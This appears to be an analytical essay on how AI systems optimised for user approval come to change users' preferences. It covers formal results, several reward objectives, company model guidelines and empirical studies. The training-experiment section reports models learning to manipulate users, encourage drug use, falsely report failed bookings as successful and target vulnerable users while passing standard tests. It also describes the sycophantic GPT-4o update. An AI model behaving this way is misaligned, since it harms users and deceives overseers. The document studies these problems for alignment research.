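In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or it can do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. The score he gives each action depends on his state when the AI takes it.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

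Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob always wants to see it, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the AI maximises real-time reward, which is the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, based on his state at that step. A recommendation system that maximises clicks over time does roughly this, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

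| Horizon | Doing nothing throughout | Showing conspiracy theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 10 | −100 |
| Two steps | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| Three steps | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

With a horizon of one or two steps, the AI does best to leave Bob alone. With three, it does best to convert him at once and keep him converted. A stronger objection from natural Bob would only lengthen the horizon at which influencing him becomes optimal. If he scored his first exposure at −1,000, that horizon would be thirteen steps.

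Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, which they call Theorem 1. It covers cases with two cognitive states, no element of chance, and an action that moves the person permanently from the first state to the second. Suppose the person's long-run average score per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it. For any sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will then make the change. A one-off cost, however large, is eventually smaller than a gain that recurs at every step. If Alice's assistant loses 50 points by talking her out of her diet and then gains half a point every evening, it breaks even after 100 evenings. (The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who returns to his natural state when the AI stops, but the reasoning is the same.)

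The theorem means that a designer who rewards long-run satisfaction can't assume the system will leave people's wants unchanged. It doesn't imply that the change is harmful, since teaching someone to enjoy reading could also meet its conditions. It also doesn't establish that a system will discover the optimal policy in training.

To defend real-time reward by saying that Bob really is better off as a conspiracy theorist if the numbers are right, someone has to assume that the two Bobs score on the same scale. Pettigrew's method of weighing a person's selves had the same problem. Letting natural Bob's objection grow with the horizon might protect him, but influenced Bob could then inflate his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

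Shortening a system's planning horizon removes some incentives to influence users but creates others. Clickbait gets an immediate click, then makes users distrust the site. A recommendation system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may account for the later losses, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also allows strategies that take many steps, such as getting users addicted. The best horizon therefore depends on which kinds of influence are possible in a particular product, which its designers may not know in advance.

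### Derek the reluctant poet

Another remedy is to score everything by the person's initial preferences, so that the assistant gains nothing by making her easier to please later.

Carroll and colleagues test this idea with a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and score each further step of it −10. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will make him a poet and keep encouraging him indefinitely. After a hundred steps as a poet, his scores total −1,000, but the assistant ignores them because the original Derek would still approve.

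Making Derek's initial preferences the assistant's fixed target doesn't stop them from changing. He starts out wanting to be a poet, and the assistant's help turns him into someone who doesn't. The assistant has no incentive to change his mind, but living the life he asked for changes it.

Derek arguably accepted that writing poetry might make him unhappy, since he wanted to do it either way. That is a reasonable argument for helping him start, but a much weaker one for keeping him at it after he has tried it and wants to stop, and a good friend would probably help him stop as well as start.

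An AI that serves people's initial preferences can also have a reason to stop them from developing new ones. Carroll and colleagues imagine a player in the cooking game Overcooked who at first enjoys only delivering finished soups but comes to enjoy whatever she does. A robot teammate that serves her initial tastes has a reason to stop her from putting an onion in the pot, even when this would raise the team's score, because she might start to like it. A robot that maximises her real-time reward instead has an incentive to change her tastes. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so she would have more to enjoy if she liked adding onions, and the robot might block the plates until she does.

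Asking people again from time to time may not help. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, a developer who updates the system's record of his preferences will learn that he wants more conspiracy theories.

### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which gives a different answer to whose evaluation should count.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
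|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, as they are then | The AI gains by making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything that happened | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob is best even with one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can block new preferences, or push Derek into a life he dislikes |
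| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that path, and Derek still becomes a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | The AI often can't do anything useful |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | The AI is less capable and may still choose clickbait |
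| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen in advance | Somebody has to choose the version, and the AI may still turn the person into someone else |
| Unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) | Every version the person could become | Often only inaction is acceptable to all of them |

Several of these objectives resemble existing practice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, is close to final reward because raters judge a response after reading it. A response that flatters them or hides its faults can improve their opinion of it. The match is approximate, since a rater who reads one answer has much less time to change than a user who talks to an assistant every day.

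Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward objective, and extrapolated preferences in general belong in the same category. They see nothing wrong with this objective if the chosen reward function leads to good behaviour, but choosing that function requires the kind of value judgement that the model was supposed to clarify. Simple rules for choosing don't work. It seems right to privilege the version of Bob from before the influence, but the version of Derek who has tried being a poet would give better advice than his earlier self, because he would tell the assistant to leave that earlier self alone.

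An extrapolated Derek would know in advance how the poet's life would feel. This might change his mind, but it might not, since his ambition never depended on being happy. Railton's informed adviser does somewhat better because he has to ask what he would want if he were about to live the life himself. An AI that pursued the adviser's verdict would still need a rule for what to do when the actual Derek rejected it.

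The last objective avoids choosing between versions. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person considers it at least as good as having the AI do nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one it can't improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another. Alice's assistant could find her a healthy dish that tastes as good as a burger, since the January and March Alices would both welcome it. It couldn't encourage or discourage the diet, because either way one of them would have preferred silence. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because each exposure leaves natural Bob 110 points worse off than doing nothing would.

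The rule gives a veto to every version of a person that the AI could bring about, including those that only outrageous manipulation would produce. If an assistant could persuade Alice to hate vegetables, that possible Alice could veto its suggestion of vegetable soup. As AI systems become more persuasive, they can bring about more versions of a person, so the rule can only become stricter. Carroll and colleagues accept that it may be too cautious, but suggest that if no action is clearly better than inaction, developers might ask whether to build the system at all.

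The rule can also be too permissive. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI could frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. The rule allows this because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. But his own score falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and still missing his target. The rule misses this harm because each version judges only the actions and the water, not the change that makes Charlie more anxious.

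### Training on simulated users

The examples so far concern ideal policies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what language models actually learn when they are rewarded for user approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs up or down. They then trained it towards the kinds of replies that had earned approval and repeated the cycle.

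They used four settings in which they expected trouble. In the first, users who liked being encouraged told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. In the second, users asked an assistant to book a trip but couldn't see that its booking tool had failed. In the third, undecided users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the fourth, users asked about politics.

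Within a few rounds of training, the models were encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. They also left out the dangers of harmful choices and agreed with users' political views, however extreme. Similar behaviour emerged in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Only some of this is preference change. A false claim about a booking misleads users about something they can't see, without changing what they want. The booking assistant also sometimes tried to change what users wanted, for example by asking whether they were sure about going to New York in such weather. The undecided users are closer to Bob, because the model made them much more likely to choose the harmful option. But the researchers had set up the simulation so that users who chose it enjoyed the experience and then rated the chatbot more highly, a setup the researchers admit is unrealistic.

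In another experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded bad advice. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave them harmful advice while treating the others properly. This happened even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. A developer who checked only average behaviour would probably have missed the problem.

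The researchers tried two main remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. The therapy model remained harmful but did better on the standard tests, which could give developers false confidence. They then had another language model filter the training data by removing conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, but the booking assistant switched from lying to a tactic that is harder to detect, talking users out of the trip.

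Williams and colleagues also had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes alongside plans to deceive them. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Even so, the result is a warning for anyone who wants an AI to act on a person's deeper interests, because training on approval can produce a system that cites those interests, sincerely or not, to justify whatever earned approval.

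The experiments don't test Theorem 1, because the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. The experiments also involved no real users, partly for ethical reasons. A related problem appeared in a product with real users in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering.

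Experiments on social media show that software can affect people's attitudes outside the laboratory. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites one in which researchers altered the Facebook feeds of 689,003 people and very slightly changed the emotions those people expressed. In another, people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. Because they gave up the whole platform, the experiment can't separate the effect of its algorithms from that of users' friends or the news. Neither experiment is direct evidence about a personal assistant, which can tailor what it says to one person for years.

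### Which influence is legitimate

People often want to be influenced, and pay teachers, coaches and therapists to do it. Nora Ammann calls the task of separating acceptable from unacceptable change the problem of legitimate value change. Reward functions alone can't solve it. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer that can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but is glad of them once she is energised. The rewards are exactly the same as in Bob's case, with exercise in place of conspiracy theories, so anyone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone must be relying on something other than the rewards.

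Carroll and colleagues agree that adding more to the model, such as whether the AI gave the person false information, might separate the cases, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant for a general-purpose assistant. They add that their reward functions can't directly represent a person's opinion about being changed. For example, Alice may be happy if an argument changes her mind but furious if flattery does, even if she ends up eating the same dinner.

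Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will influence people, and they criticise unambiguous desirability because an AI that followed it would so often do nothing. In their proposal, an AI tries to improve a person's well-being while meeting five conditions on how it changes her. They treat preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values.

| Condition | What it requires | Can anyone measure it? |
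|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The layers of a person's preferences don't conflict too much | Only after someone decides how to separate the layers |
| Reflective endorsement | The person doesn't strongly regret the result at the end | Partly, by asking, but the AI may have influenced the answer |
| Bounded influence | Preferences don't move too far or too fast from a baseline | On average, with a comparison group, but not for one person |
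| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind preferences don't get worse | Often, if the facts are known |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less the AI knows about what the person wants, the more it protects future options | Only after someone decides which options matter |

For bounded influence, they compare the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

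Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Here d is a measure of distance. The sum of Δ(t) over all steps must stay within a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a limit δ.

As written, the formula keeps penalising a lasting change after the person's preferences have stopped moving. If an assistant shifts Alice's preferences by one unit by teaching her to enjoy vegetables, every later day adds another unit to the total. A budget of 100 would run out after 100 days, even though her tastes changed only on the first. The formula can also miss large changes because it compares averages. Suppose Alice would have stayed at 0 without the assistant's influence, but the assistant is equally likely to make her a fanatical dieter, at +10, or a fanatical burger-eater, at −10. Her expected position is still 0, so the measured influence is zero. Counting only new movement would fix the first problem, and averaging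 the distances instead of measuring the distance between averages would fix the second.

Someone also has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some cases and a human tutor in others. They concede that non-intervention is a poor standard when a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. But a designer who can choose the baseline has a good deal of control over which influence counts as excessive.

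Epistemic integrity is easier to check. It requires that the expected error in a relevant belief b doesn't rise from one step to the next:

E[error(b_{t+1})] ≤ error(b_t)

If Alice thinks a burger has a 50% chance of harming her and the true figure is 10%, her squared error is 0.16. An assistant that frightened her into believing 80% would raise the error to 0.49 and violate the condition. But an assistant that falsely told her there was no risk would lower it to 0.01 and satisfy the condition. The condition therefore needs a separate rule against lying, such as the one Kazeev and Phan propose. The condition also doesn't cover true statements that an assistant selects to change what Alice cares about.

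The conditions give mixed results for the assistant that soothed Alice. Coherence and endorsement count in the assistant's favour, because she ends up contented, her preferences conflict less and she endorses the outcome. Epistemic integrity rules the assistant out only if the soothing left her with worse beliefs about her health. The limit on influence and the protection of her options depend on tolerances, distance measures and baselines that Kanwal and Tran leave open. They report no experiments.

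It may be easier to judge how a change happens than how far it goes. Callard's music students know what they are trying to change, can hear other opinions and can leave, whereas someone in a cult may have none of these protections. An assistant could give Alice similar protections by telling her when and why it is trying to persuade her, and by stopping when she asks. This standard would rule out the soothing assistant even if everything it said was true, because it never told her what it was doing. The standard is weaker against influence that nobody intends, such as when people come to prefer whatever the assistant lists first.

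Alice could also say in advance which kinds of influence she accepts. She might allow arguments and reminders but forbid flattery and late-night pictures of burgers. Other things would have influenced her answer too, but she would give it before the assistant had much chance to shape it. She could revise it later, preferably after someone other than the assistant had shown her how her choices had changed.

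Developers could check for unintended influence with a randomised trial. For six months, half the volunteers would use an assistant that makes suggestions, and half would use one that only carries out requests. Researchers would record everyone's preferences, beliefs and habits before and after, and compare the two groups. They would also have to look for small numbers of users who changed a lot, since a change confined to 2% of people would hardly move the average. The trial could show how much the suggestions changed people, but the volunteers and researchers would still have to judge which changes were welcome.

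## How AI developers handle the gap between requests and long-term interests

AI developers have to decide what a model should do when a user asks for something that may be bad for them, even though no one has settled which kinds of influence people would welcome. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published the instructions they give their models. Both companies start from what the user asks for, but Anthropic says more about the user's long-term good, while OpenAI relies more on rules about whose instructions take priority.

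### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants its model Claude to have. Carlsmith, who doubts that idealised selves can settle what a person should value, wrote significant parts of it. Anthropic also has Claude use the text to write example conversations and rank possible responses, which can then help train later models. Some of the judgements that shape Claude therefore come from a model applying a written standard instead of from human raters.

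Anthropic wants its model Claude to pay attention to five things when it helps a user. The first is the user's immediate desires, which Claude should interpret neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, but someone who wants their essay to flow better probably doesn't want new content. The second is the user's final goals, or the reasons behind the request. If Claude is fixing one bug in a program and notices others, it should mention them. The third is background desiderata, which are standards the user might not think to state, such as keeping the program in the same language. The last two are the user's autonomy, meaning their right to make decisions about their own life, and their well-being, including their long-term flourishing.

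The first three amount to serving a person's intent, and respect for autonomy also favours doing what she asks. Only well-being could clearly count against a request, but in Anthropic's examples it doesn't stop Claude from doing the task. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude should say so and then try to fix it her way. If she mentions that her boss will fire her unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

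Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude can supply it. But if she has said that she wants to improve her own skills, simply supplying the code may not be in her interest. Claude can also support someone who relies on it emotionally, while showing that it cares about her having other support in her life.

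This test appeals to an extrapolated preference, but Anthropic doesn't specify how much the person would know, how long she would think, or when in her life she would reflect. The last omission matters most for dependence. Someone who has let an assistant run her life for a year may endorse the arrangement partly because she can no longer imagine managing alone. In practice, the test requires much less than Yudkowsky's procedure, because Claude can go by what the person has said about her goals and what it can reasonably infer from the conversation.

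Anthropic also tries to guard against paternalism. Claude shouldn't assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask if a request is genuinely ambiguous. It can judge what is good for people without imposing its own theory by drawing on common ideas about being a good presence in someone's life. People generally see flattery, manipulation and enabling unhealthy patterns as harmful, moralising as disrespectful, and honesty and support for a person's growth as signs of care. These are social norms, much like the ones Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, with a trusted friend as the model. It is clear how they apply to the assistant that soothed Alice, but less clear how they apply to tonight's burger, because ordering it might enable an unhealthy pattern and refusing might be paternalistic.

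### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the company's assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". OpenAI wants to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by system rules from OpenAI, instructions from developers who build products on its models, instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which the context of a conversation can override. OpenAI puts as many of its defaults as possible at this lowest level, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

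When instructions conflict, OpenAI wants its assistant to follow the one with more authority, or the later one if they have equal authority. The assistant should also consider what the user is trying to achieve beyond the literal request. Someone who says "clean up my desktop" doesn't want to lose all their files. The assistant should ask a question when the right action depends on an assumption about the user's goals, and it shouldn't follow an instruction that it suspects is a mistake. It should also give people the information they need to make their own decisions.

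OpenAI limits this deference partly by promising not to allow the use of its models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". This resembles the proposal to protect agency, but it is a prohibition rather than a goal for the model to maximise. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, reasoning that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*). How much a model defers to a user's request may therefore depend partly on the user's age.

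| Instruction | Company | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Read requests neither too literally nor too liberally | Anthropic | What the person now asks for |
| Voice concerns, then respect her decision | Anthropic | What she now asks for |
| Accept reliance she would endorse on reflection | Anthropic | What she would want on reflection |
| Give weight to her long-term flourishing | Anthropic | Her well-being |
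| Avoid flattery, manipulation and moralising | Anthropic | Social norms |
| Follow the later of two instructions with equal authority | OpenAI | What she now asks for |
| Ask when the right action depends on her goals | OpenAI | Her present intent |
| Don't undermine human autonomy | OpenAI | Her agency |

Both companies combine the views, but they settle conflicts differently. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgement, so it leaves Claude to balance the five considerations case by case. It accepts that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. OpenAI argues that broad goals can't determine what to do when they conflict, so it fixes an order of authority in advance. A user can more easily predict what OpenAI's rules require, but a rule based on which instruction came last applies whether or not she was thinking clearly when she gave it.

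### The GPT-4o update

A company can tell a model not to flatter people and still train it to do so. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, although the company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

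OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers can show how changes that seem harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 8 points and a flattering reply 5, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If w is the weight on users' ratings, the totals are

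candid = 8(1 − w) + 5w

flattering = 5(1 − w) + 9w

The candid reply scores higher as long as w is below 3/7, or about 43%. If w starts at 35%, the candid reply still scores higher after one change that raises w by five percentage points. A second such change brings w to 45%, and training then favours the flattering reply.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before the launch. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update because of these users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The test was badly suited to finding the fault because it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of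 approval the company had just added to training.

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that a single default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

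OpenAI's own early account gives no figures, so we can't tell from it how much of the change came from the thumbs signal. It does show that users' approval in the moment can conflict with the standards a company has set for its model. OpenAI still wants the assistant to defer to users in conversation, but it has since committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

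### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers, including the lead author, worked at Anthropic. The researchers consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Because a transcript rarely shows someone's values, they mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes.

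To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild distortion of reality, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counts as severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates.

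| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Distorted beliefs are the most common problem at the severe level, but at the moderate level distorted actions are about twice as common as either of the other two problems. This may be partly because a conversation counts as severe for actions only if the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life, which a single conversation will rarely show.

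Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. The severe rate for beliefs is low, but it would amount to about 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot that had 100 million.

The model's ratings are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

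People usually sought Claude's judgment unprompted, with questions such as "what should I do" and "am I wrong", and Claude gave them a verdict or a script instead of helping them work out what they thought. In some conversations about dating, it wrote messages word for word and told the user how many hours to wait before sending them. Sharma and colleagues judge such deference by whether the person ends up with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that go against her own values. They don't regard all of it as harmful. People reasonably defer to doctors, and losing a skill need not disempower anyone, as when people who have GPS forget how to navigate by the stars.

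They also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In about 1 in 5,600, the user had done something that seemed not to fit her values. Typically, she had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following an assistant's advice may never return to say so.

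### What the ratings show

Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. But the share was well below average when users seemed to have already acted or made a value judgement against their own values. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs up than average.

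The ratings compare different conversations. Nobody rated the same one twice, so they don't show that people approved at the time and regretted it later, although Anthropic describes a gap between how people see these conversations in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. Part of the difference in ratings follows from how the researchers identified harm. They treated expressed regret as one of the main signs that someone had acted against her values, and a person who has just told Claude that it made her do stupid things is unlikely to give it a thumbs up.

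The ratings therefore can't show how many of the satisfied users would change their minds on reflection. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and no user saw what a less directive assistant would have written. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. A thumbs up shows that a user approved at one moment, given what she believed then, not that she would approve after the informed and calm deliberation that Arneson described.

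The results for false beliefs do count against using people's approval as a substitute for what they would endorse on reflection. If Claude has wrongly convinced a user that her colleagues are spying on her, she may be grateful for its help, but only because she still believes they are.

In other cases the satisfied users may be right. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. Someone who hates writing condolence letters might think it over for a month and still be glad that Claude wrote one for her. Alice's refusal rule also hands a decision to her assistant, and she was acting on her values when she made the rule. To separate such cases from the harmful ones, researchers would have to follow up with the same people later. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews and studies that follow users across many conversations.

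Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations over the period, especially after May 2025. The researchers can't say why. Claude may have changed, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models may also make fewer simple errors, so that users send less feedback about them and personal conversations make up a larger share of the sample.

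### Whether models follow the documents

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. Sharma and colleagues tested one possible cause, the preference model (also called a reward model). They wrote 3,600 conversations in which a user invited Claude to take over a judgement or decision, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each and used the preference model to pick the best. If the preference model discouraged disempowerment, the chosen replies should have been disempowering less often when there were more to pick from.

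The number of replies made little difference to the rate of disempowering ones. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, neither reduced that rate nor raised it much. Users tended to rate such conversations favourably, so the thumbs data alone would have suggested a worse result. But the result also means that this part of training does little to enforce what Anthropic wrote about reliance.

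The test's prompts were artificial, and its AI grader sometimes judged identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". A model could learn to pass the test by adding the phrase, without leaving the user any freer to decide. Claude models also wrote the prompts and replies and graded the results, so the test is not independent.

Sharma and colleagues mention HumanAgencyBench, a set of tests that Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025 to measure how often assistants support people's agency. They also cite a study in which people who talked to a sycophantic AI about a real conflict became less willing to repair the relationship, and two randomised trials of sustained use that found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. The conflict study and the trials measure effects on people, which matter more than whether a model follows its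 instructions, but they don't show whether it does.

OpenAI's rules would be easier to test directly than Anthropic's. Testers could give an assistant two contradictory instructions from the same user and check whether it follows the later one. To test whether Claude gives "appropriate weight" to someone's flourishing, they would first have to agree on what weight is appropriate, and reasonable graders could disagree.

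### Applying the rules to Alice

Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should order Alice's food, because her refusal rule and tonight's message are both user instructions and the later one explicitly cancels the earlier one. The answer would be less clear if she had asked for a burger without mentioning the rule. Her request would contradict the rule, which suggests that the rule no longer applies. But OpenAI also tells the assistant to lean towards treating earlier context as still relevant when it can't tell whether the user has changed the subject, and to consider how much time has passed. Since Alice made her rule for this situation, the assistant should probably ask whether she wants to drop it.

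Anthropic's considerations conflict here. Alice's immediate desire is for the burger, while her final goal may still be to get healthier. But her dinner is clearly a decision within her own life, and the example of the bug suggests that Claude should voice any concern and then do as she asks. It would probably remind her of the rule once and place the order, since more reminders would start to look like moralising. The assistant would therefore order the burger under either company's rules, but Anthropic's give it more reason to mention her health first.

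Alice could get a firmer rule by using a different product. Both companies let a business that builds on their models give instructions that its users can't override. A dieting app could tell the assistant to keep refusing fast food requests for a day after a user cancels her rule, and Alice could choose that app in January because she expected to weaken in March. The assistant would then follow the arrangement she had signed up for over her message tonight. But the app's developer would decide how long the delay lasts and how she can leave, and a company that earns money from her subscription may not want to make leaving easy.
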